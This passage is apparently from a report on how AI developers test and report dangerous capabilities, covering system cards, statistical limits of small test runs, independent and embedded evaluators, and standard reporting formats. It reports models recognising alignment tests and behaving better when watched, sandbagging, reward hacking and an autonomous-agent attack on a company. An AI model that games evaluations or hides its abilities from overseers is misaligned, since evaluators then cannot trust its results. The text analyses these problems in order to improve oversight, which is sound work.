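- the exact model version, the safeguards that were active and the elicitation methods
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs
- human scores or another point of comparison
- the conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, and any notable disagreements about it

The last group also covers how long people had to interpret the results before release. This is useful to know because a team that gets its results the day before a launch can hardly change the decision.

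Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, each of 16 was at least partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what would prove the conclusion wrong. Each company met a smaller share on its own, even on its best-reported test. Google at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23, and OpenAI 11 of 20.

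All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, which came out after the reports, so the companies could not have followed it. The comparison also involved judgment, though the researchers invited the companies to dispute their findings. The clearest example doesn't depend on how the researchers scored the reports. OpenAI tested o3 and an older model, o1, on a virology test, asking for one correct answer per question. It reported 59% for both models, which suggested no progress. When the test's maker, SecureBio, required models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's easier format may have been close to saturation, and its results didn't show this improvement in a dangerous area.

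STREAM covers how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could meet every criterion while describing a poor test, but the detail would let readers see that it was poor.

### What late-2026 system cards fixed

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts its biology tests into those that inform the decision about the "High" threshold, those that inform the decision about the higher "Critical" threshold, and those that are "informational". This fixes one of the problems from 2025, when readers often couldn't tell which tests a decision depended on. Readers still need to know what score would cross each threshold.

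Some of the newer tests are also small. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training. That is too few results to measure small changes in ability, and OpenAI reasonably calls the test exploratory.

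Anthropic gives much more detail in its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had crossed CB-1 and concludes that it hasn't crossed CB-2. For each automated test, the company defines a level of performance it considers notable.

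| Test | Threshold it informs | Notable if the model | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Scores above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | Matches the expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | CB-1 | Meets every criterion for all 10 pathogens with at least one method | Did so for 1 of 10 |
| Designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Beats 75% of human participants | Yes |
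| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Beats a simple use of a specialized model | Yes |

Mythos 5.1 reached the notable level on both CB-2 tests. Anthropic calls these tests "necessary but insufficient", meaning that failing them would be evidence that a model is below CB-2, but passing them doesn't prove that it is above. This design is reasonable, but once a model passes, the tests no longer support a claim that it is below CB-2. The RNA test also has a higher level, which a model reaches if its average score beats the best of the 57 human participants. Mythos 5.1 apparently didn't reach it, although one of its eight attempts beat the best human at prediction. If attackers could generate several designs and keep the best, the average would be the wrong figure to use.

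Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends on people who tried to get dangerous help from the model. Biology experts gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, and none rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. They found that the model rarely had new ideas, reassured users about real obstacles and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. These are good reasons to doubt that it could replace such a specialist.

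Other results in the card are less reassuring. Two of the three chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it zero. This difference may reflect the users' skill as much as the model's. In a harmless exercise about protecting crops, five teams worked with the model, and graders could not reliably tell the plant disease specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists. This suggests that the model can make up for some missing expertise, though not that it can replace a world-leading weapons expert.

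The tests also may not have elicited the model's full abilities. The experts mostly used an earlier "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic had not trained to refuse harmful requests, but it still sometimes refused or underperformed. Anthropic suspects that some of the disqualifying weaknesses were worse in this version than in the released model. Better prompts and harnesses also partly corrected these weaknesses. Anthropic admits that this modestly lowers its confidence. The card is inconsistent about which version was tested, because its summary states that every evaluation used the final one.

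Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the model hasn't crossed the CB-2 threshold, but wants "clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". In one exercise, no team's plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic could have said in advance whether a 5 or an 8 would change its conclusion.

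Even when a threshold is a number, a developer can't confidently claim to be below it if an estimate's range includes it. One of Anthropic's conditions for its automated AI research designation is that AI has caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of AI progress. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not caused this, and it didn't apply the designation to Mythos 5.2 either. Mowshowitz objects that a few days before the 5.2 release, METR had estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3.

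Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A developer may learn that its old threshold was badly defined, but it should then report how its current models would have done under that threshold. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the new threshold is better or just more convenient for the developer.

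For some dangers, developers no longer claim that their models are incapable. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system in expert-led tests, and built working attacks on them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI also rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

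A developer that assumes its model is dangerous no longer has to prove that the model can't do something dangerous, but it must show that its safeguards work. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an early version with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off. That version rarely refused requests to help evade DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them.

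### What a run of failures shows

Suppose a model tries a dangerous task ten times and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the failures leave plausible:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the true success rate |
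|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If a model fails all n attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate is about 3/n when n is at least 30. For 10 attempts, the exact bound is 26%, so a developer that reports "0 out of 10" should add that the true rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

Even a low upper bound on the success rate may not be reassuring if attackers can retry. If the true rate equals the upper bound, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters more for hacking than for attacks in which each attempt takes months in a laboratory.

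Ten failed attempts can be weak evidence that a model cannot do something. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated cyberattacks, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. If an earlier model had failed all ten attempts, its true success rate could still have been 26%. A developer that said the earlier model "cannot" complete the attack might therefore have been describing a model almost as capable as the newer one.

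Running more attempts doesn't fix bad elicitation. If the harness lacks a tool that the model needs, the model will fail all 300 attempts just as it would fail 10, and the 1% bound won't apply to an attacker who has the tool. The bound also applies only to the task that the testers ran, and ten failures at one attack are weak evidence that the model would fail at a different one.

### When a model recognizes a test

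A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A model that recognizes a test has a better opportunity to do this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes evaluation awareness among Chinese models rising from almost none to near the American level in a few months.

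Considering the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for cases where this awareness affected a real choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found such cases in 43% of Mythos 5.2's alignment test transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic gave little indication of how the choices changed, or by how much. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a better idea of the effect. When peralice added a line telling the model that its task was part of a test of its behavior, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

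These findings are about alignment tests, which measure what a model chooses to do. A model that thinks it is being tested this way has an obvious reason to behave better than usual. Capability tests measure what a model can do when it tries, and knowing that a programming problem is part of an exam doesn't make it harder. So the 96% is not evidence that capability scores are wrong, but it is more relevant when a high score would have consequences the model might try to avoid, such as restrictions on its use, or when the task looks harmful and the model has learned to refuse such tasks. For example, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 sometimes underperformed on biology tasks. Whatever the cause, a developer that treated those scores as the model's full ability would underestimate the danger.

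Developers can test for this by repeating peralice's comparison on a capability test, with and without a line that identifies it as a test. They can also compare results on harmful tasks with results on harmless ones that need the same skills, and investigate any large gap. More realistic tests help too. AISI built software that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, which substantially reduced how often models considered that someone might be testing them. None of these methods can prove that a model isn't holding back, and Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

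### What to withhold

Publishing a dangerous-capability test in full could help attackers. The questions may describe steps toward a weapon, and a successful answer may be a set of instructions. Even a score alone can draw attackers' attention to the model that would be most useful to them. Developers should still report the number of questions, the number of attempts, the model version, the active safeguards, the threshold and the margin of error. These details would rarely help anyone build a weapon, and readers need all of them to judge the claim.

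For the rest, a developer can redact the dangerous passages. In its 2025 report on Opus 4, Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example. Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or only the recall of facts. Publishing one question with the sensitive words removed would have made this much clearer. The other 32 would have stayed secret, so the test would still have been useful for later models.

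A summary is safer but much harder to check. For example, Anthropic's evidence that AI has not doubled the company's pace of progress includes internal measurements, many of which it redacted from the public version of its risk report. Those numbers matter because METR's estimate was very close to the threshold.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government's AI security institute, and include that party's statement in the report. The public then doesn't have to trust only the company that wants to release the model, though it does have to trust the third party. The reviewers should say what they saw and whether they agree with the conclusion, because readers learn little from a statement that confirms only that the developer shared its results.

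## Having someone independent run the tests

A reviewer who reads a developer's secret evidence still depends on the developer to have tested the model properly. Having the outsider run the tests is safer. But companies describe many arrangements as "independent", including some in which the developer picks the tester, pays for the work and approves the report. In those cases, even a tester from a separate organization can't decide what to publish.

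### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tests | Who pays | What the testers see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs a public test (OpenAI on SWE-bench Verified) | The developer, from tests that others wrote | The developer | Everything | The developer |
| An outsider tests the released product (Artificial Analysis, Vals AI) | The outsider | Usually the outsider | What customers see | The outsider |
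| An outsider tests before release under contract (METR) | The outsider, within an agreed scope | Often the developer, though some testers decline payment | Early versions, sometimes without safeguards | The outsider, but the developer may have to approve |
| Evaluators work inside the company (Transluce, Accenture) | Both sides, by negotiation | Varies | Internal models, records and some of the staff | The evaluator, after the developer's redactions or sign-off |
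| A government body tests (the UK's AISI, the US CAISI) | The government | Taxpayers | Released models, and early versions that developers agree to share | The government, which may keep results secret |

The table is ordered only roughly from least to most independent, because testers with more access often have less freedom to publish. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work such as law and finance, can publish a bad score without anyone's permission. But they usually have only a customer's access, and most people still quote the developer's own numbers.

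ARC Prize combines two of these arrangements. It had results for GPT-6 Astra in time for the launch, but it tested the model on its own unpublished games and reported both scores, including the lower one that OpenAI left out of its announcement.

Contracts can tightly restrict outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with them. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements and must get OpenAI's written approval before they publish. Anything an unreleased model writes counts as confidential. OpenAI offers to pay all testers, and payment never depends on the results.

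In one case, we know what a developer's control over a reviewer's write-up changed. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for estimating how dangerous its gpt-oss models could become if attackers trained them further. METR had recommended that OpenAI set clear criteria for its risk thresholds, and its write-up originally compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had responded. METR took out the comparison at the request of OpenAI, which considers drafts confidential. This small edit removed evidence about whether OpenAI had followed the advice, though METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

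Government testers don't need a developer's money, but they usually need its cooperation to see a model before release, and they have interests of their own. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. That may well have been right, but CAISI was not a neutral judge even though it was independent of DeepSeek, because the Commerce Department promotes American industry.

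### Testing every model before launch

In 2026, the person who wrote OpenAI's post about the faults in SWE-bench Verified proposed that third parties produce all the benchmark scores in launch announcements. The developer would give a third party access to the model at least a week before launch and say which benchmarks it wanted. The third party would run them with a standard setup and publish the results on launch day, whatever they were. If the developer preferred its own harness, the third party would run that too and report both scores. Ideally, the testers would be nonprofits funded by AI companies, governments and donors. They would not depend on any single funder, and no AI company would have a seat on the board.

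The weeks before a launch are chaotic, so the writer doesn't assume that developers fiddle with their setups on purpose. A team might plan ten runs of a test, lose three to technical problems, and report the average of five runs because everyone else is ready to release the model. An outside tester with a published procedure would have less reason to improvise.

Under the proposal, the developer would still choose the benchmarks, so it could leave out the ones it expected to do badly on. The tester could prevent this by also running a core set of benchmarks on every model. A developer could also submit ten versions of a model and launch the one that scored best, and luck would again inflate the reported score. The tester should publish how many versions it received. It would also have to confirm that customers got the version it tested. The writer admits this is hard, but it seems essential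 after Llama 4.

A week is also a tight deadline. METR needs one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and ARC Prize had time to test Claude Opus 5 at only one level of reasoning effort.

It isn't obvious why a developer would agree to any of this. The writer hopes that once one company accepts outside testing, its rivals' refusals will stand out, but as with other kinds of openness, that works only if buyers notice. The writer also suggests that governments and large companies could require an outside test before they sign a big contract, which seems more promising. Many large buyers already run their own tests, so a shared one could save them money.

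### Crash tests and audits

The proposal relies on two precedents. One is Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers don't have to take part, and at first they complained that the tests were so severe that no car could get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. Carmakers now cooperate because good ratings sell cars. Euro NCAP also changes its tests over time and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. Many AI developers don't do this in their launch tables.

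This is good evidence that voluntary testing can work when buyers care about the results. But crash tests have advantages that AI benchmarks lack. A crash in a laboratory is fairly similar to one on the road, while passing a benchmark item may be a poor predictor of whether a model can do a job. A car is also finished when it leaves the factory, whereas a model's behavior depends on the harness, and the developer can update the model after the test.

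Carmakers can still design for the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American group, introduced a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened their cars. When the institute later tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings in the original test, only one did equally well. An AI tester likewise needs to change its items and formats, or it will measure how well developers prepared for the test.

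The other precedent is financial auditing. The United States developed common accounting rules after the Great Depression, and in 2002, after another series of scandals, it created a board to oversee auditors. The proposal is stricter than auditing in one way, because the testers would produce the numbers themselves, while an auditor mostly checks numbers the company has produced. But the law requires listed companies to have an audit, and auditors work to a common accounting standard. AI developers can ignore a voluntary tester, and nobody has settled on common rules for running the tests.

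Financial auditing also shows how payment can compromise independence, because companies pay their own auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts. An auditor that hopes to sell a client more work has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Reforms in 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited.

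### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside testers have seen a model only when it was nearly finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some risks. Apollo, a safety lab that studies whether models deceive their developers, cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version couldn't have caught it.

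In September 2026, after details of that attack came out, leaders of several AI companies promised to host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends that the evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

An embedded evaluator could also check capability claims. Only somebody inside the company can see how many variants it tested, which benchmarks it ran but left out, and how much effort went into a dangerous-capability test on which the model scored low. Few of the early programs seem designed to check these things. OpenAI's first four concentrate on alignment and safeguards.

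### The dispute over publication

An evaluator with full access is of little use to the public if the company controls the report. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company should not be able to edit evaluators' main findings, and OpenAI took a similar position within days. On September 22 it published its principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

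*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarizes an October 13 Reuters report that both companies had sought much more control than their promises suggested. Two people who knew about the talks told Reuters that until at least October 5 both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that people working inside one company could take its secrets to another. The two sides discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. One of the sources said that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

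Anthropic replied that the report's description didn't apply to all of its work with evaluators. Evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish, but a firm still getting to know Anthropic's models needs the company's approval for its reports. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve entire reports. It said it normally removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose when the cuts are large.

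The sources were anonymous, but the companies' own statements support part of what they said. If Anthropic can refuse to sign off a new firm's report, that firm doesn't decide for itself what to publish. The rules in OpenAI's reply are also looser than those in the contract excerpts it published in 2025, which required its written approval, though OpenAI may have changed its policy since. Stan also mentions a contract some AI companies already use that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, so strict control is not the only workable arrangement.

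OpenAI announced its first embedded evaluators on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo, METR, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it controls the rest of the report, will list the access it was refused, and will give an unredacted version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

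Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. When OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which is useful because readers will at least know that something is missing.

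Critics say the program falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-level". OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

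Even with complete access, an evaluator gives the public evidence only by testing a stated claim, explaining the method and publishing the result. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence in its title and asks how to ensure that the results of access are useful. In Transluce's pilot, for example, staff will examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish the results, so readers will learn nothing about that model from the report.

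### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

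Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but Accenture has another conflict of interest. It helps businesses and governments use AI, and in December 2025 it announced a large partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. A damaging report could hurt Accenture's sales. On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations. Its first condition is that evaluators have no other significant business with the AI companies they assess, and Accenture appears to fail it. Some of the signatories, including the heads of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, run testing organizations that could gain from stricter rules, but the condition is sensible, as the case of Enron's auditor showed.

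Some evaluators don't take payment from the developers they test. Transluce isn't charging for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. AVERI, an auditing institute, examined Google DeepMind without compensation. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of their models. Free use also has value, so this policy reduces the conflict of interest without removing it. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested pooled industry funding as one way to pay for audits on a larger scale.

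The best-known conflict of this kind involved FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems from Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, far more than any earlier model. In January 2025 it became widely known that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and admitted it should have pushed harder to be open. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

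Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement. But when Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored only about 10%. There were innocent explanations for the low score. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and Epoch AI had updated the problem set. Most readers would probably have accepted these explanations more easily without the conflict of interest.

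Epoch AI then publicly described what OpenAI owned and could see, and withheld the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. It also promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start. Withholding the solutions is the most useful of these changes, because readers can compare a model's scores on the two sets of problems. They should be suspicious if the model does much better on problems whose solutions its developer has seen than on equally hard problems whose solutions were withheld.

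### Checking a developer's account

Outsiders can sometimes do useful work without special access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, saying that the model was unusually good at hacking. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was unclear whether the model was much more useful in practice for finding flaws.

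This was more informative than a verdict of "true" or "hype" because it separated two abilities that the announcement had made easy to confuse. A journalist could do something similar by asking for the evidence behind each half of a claim. But such a review can only be as good as the evidence other people have published.

### Objections to outside testing

Secrecy is a poor reason to keep outsiders from running ordinary benchmarks, because a rival can't learn how to build a model from knowing that it passed 410 of 500 items. AI companies do have real secrets to protect, particularly from evaluators who see how they train their models. For deeper assessments, the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter accept redactions that protect intellectual property, customers, privacy and security, provided the process has a time limit. The evaluator should then state how the redactions affect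 its conclusions.

Testers also need to keep their questions private. Testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to the developer's servers, where they could end up in training data. OpenAI offers some testers an arrangement in which it doesn't keep what they send. Testers can also hold back new questions for the next model and check whether it scores lower on them than on the old ones. MINT Research quotes Carly Tryens, a writer for AVERI, who proposes secure computing environments as a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing.

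Developers also argue that outsiders get less out of a model than its makers can, which is sometimes true. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks anyone testing the capabilities of the company's models to include at least one run in Codex. It cites tests by the UK's AISI in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Results were still improving at the highest budget, so even the better score was a lower bound on what the model could do.

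On the other hand, METR once got more than twice Anthropic's score for the same Claude model on part of a set of AI research tasks. Outsiders can also correct a score that is too high. GPT-5.4's results first gave it a time horizon of about 13 hours, but METR's staff read its attempts and found that some successes were *reward hacking*, meaning the model had exploited a shortcut instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The developer can supply its best harness, and the tester can run it alongside a standard one and report both results.

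Outside testing is expensive, but a large developer can easily afford it. One run of an agent benchmark costs about $2,000, so running ten benchmarks five times each would cost around $100,000. Some tests cost much more, as the ARC-AGI-3 runs did. A small developer may not be able to afford this, which is another argument for a common fund.

The delay from independent testing is a more serious objection when rivals release models days apart. A developer that can't wait could launch with its own scores, label them as first-party results and say when an outside tester will publish results. This would be less useful than independent testing before launch, because most of the publicity comes on the first day. For claims about dangerous capabilities, though, independent testing needs to happen before launch, because a developer can't undo harm.

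The most serious objection is that evaluators depend on the companies they judge. Torchbearer Community, a campaign group, argues that AI companies set the terms for access, timing and confidentiality, and that their staff and the evaluators' staff move in the same circles. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back. The open letter therefore proposes protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering finding, but neither would force a company to invite the evaluator back. Artificial Analysis and other testers of released products are in a better position because they can buy access like any other customer. Laws could give evaluators a right to the access they can't buy.

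Torchbearer Community adds that even a trustworthy warning achieves little if nobody has to act on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly says that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight. This matters more for safety decisions than for sales, because a buyer who reads that a model did badly can choose another one.

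### Questions to ask about an "independent" result

If neither the developer nor the tester can answer most of these questions, the result deserves about as much trust as one the developer produced itself.

- Who chose the tests, and did they choose before seeing any results?
- Who ran them, with whose harness, and how large was the budget?
- Can customers use the version that the tester examined?
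- Who paid, in money or in free use of the model, and does the tester sell the developer anything else?
- Had the developer seen the questions or the answers?
- Could the developer delay, edit or block the report, and what did it remove?
- What access did the tester ask for and not get?
- How many versions of the model did the tester examine, and where are the other results?
- Did rival models take the same test under the same conditions?
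- Has this tester ever published a result that the developer disliked, and did the developer work with it again?

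## Writing a standard capability report

A developer could answer those questions, and most of the earlier ones about tests and settings, in one document that uses the same format at every launch. Researchers have proposed many formats, but developers haven't agreed on one.

### From model cards to Evaluation Cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card*, a short document that accompanies a model and explains what it is for, how well it works under different conditions and what its limits are. Model cards have little room to explain how each test worked, and later formats tried to add that detail. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists six kinds of context that evaluators should report, including who they are, what resources they had access to and who reviewed their work. STREAM, from McCaslin and colleagues, covers tests of chemical and biological dangers. *ReproEvalCard*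 (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) sets out the minimum information someone needs to repeat a test. It also reports a check of 55 papers on systems built from language models, 75% of which lacked controls for randomness.

Most of these formats require someone to fill in another form. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) instead uses software to assemble each record from material that is already public. The scores come from *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared format and public collection for test results. A language model drafts a description of each benchmark from its paper and data files.

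### Tracing a score

A launch table usually gives a model, the name of a benchmark and a number. Evaluation Cards traces the number through five levels:

- *Family*: a group of related benchmarks, such as the various versions of SWE-bench
- *Composite*: an index such as Artificial Analysis's (not every benchmark belongs to one)
- *Benchmark*: a single test with its own items and scoring method
- *Split*: a part of the benchmark, such as the algebra problems in a mathematics test
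- *Metric*: the scoring rule, such as accuracy or pass@1

Reuel and colleagues trace the statement that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH to accuracy on the "advanced math" split of MATH-500, a benchmark that belongs to the MATH family and is part of Artificial Analysis's composite. Three organizations have reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. A reader who sees only "MATH" can't tell whether such scores conflict or come from different questions.

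The project then computes four signals for each record.

| Signal | Question | What the project checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else run this test again? | Whether the record includes the necessary settings |
| Completeness | Is there enough documentation to interpret the score? | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark have an entry |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Whether it came from the developer, an outsider or both working together |
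| Comparability | Can a reader compare two scores? | Whether scores for the same model and metric differ by more than 5% of the scale |

The 5% rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for chance. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a model that solves two more on a second try gains 6.7 points and triggers the warning. On a test with thousands of questions, a 4-point gap would almost certainly mean that something had changed, but it wouldn't trigger the warning.

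### What the public record lacks

In June the collection contained 101,955 results from 30 organizations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues sorted the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked each for a few basic settings. For most benchmarks they required only the maximum length of the output and the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's answers are, and for agents they required a few more. They found that 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one required setting. Developers disclosed less than outsiders did. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark that both had reported, the developers' records included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' included 16.6% on average.

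For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Several organizations had scored the same model on the same metric in 181 cases, and their results differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of them (51.9%).

The 51.9% comes from a small, non-random sample. Reuel and colleagues also report that scores diverged in only 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporting party. That figure is probably so much lower because most of those pairs had no scores on the same metric to compare. If so, 51.9% is the better estimate of how often comparable scores disagree, but it could easily change as the collection grows.

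The completeness result needs more caution. The median benchmark had only 3 of the 28 documentation fields (10.7%), but the project had a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%. The low median therefore reflects how many benchmarks the project had yet to describe more than how well their makers had documented them.

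The project has kept adding results, and its home page, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, now covers 134,652 combinations. It reports that 78% leave at least one setting undisclosed and that scores from different parties diverge in 21% of cases. The project has changed its rules, so the drop from 96.5% to 78% doesn't show that developers have become more open. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* explains that the project now looks for up to eight settings instead of two to five, but accepts any of several details as disclosure of each one and skips some settings when the record doesn't show whether they apply.

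Missing documentation doesn't show that a score is wrong. A developer may have run a test correctly but published only the score, or put the settings in a footnote that the EvalEval Coalition's software missed. The Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* treats an empty field as a claim the developer has not made, and explicitly not as an error.

A disagreement between scores doesn't prove a mistake either. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the collection lists a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organizations may have tested different models. The audit does show that outsiders would struggle to check most scores using the public record, and that few outsiders have published a second result.

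### A one-page report

Suppose a developer called Larkfield plans to announce its model Heron with the line "82% on a leading coding benchmark, the best ever". The benchmark is MendBench, and the strongest rival model is Osprey. The names and numbers in this example are invented. A more careful colleague replaces the line with the report below.

| Part | Heron capability report, version 1.0 (invented example) |
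|---|---|
| Claim | Heron fixes about 80% of the sound tasks in MendBench, about as many as Osprey. In a trial on private code, maintainers accepted 55% of its patches unchanged. |
| Scope | Bug reports in English for Python projects, with one attempt of up to an hour. Larkfield makes no claim about other programming languages or about designing new software. |
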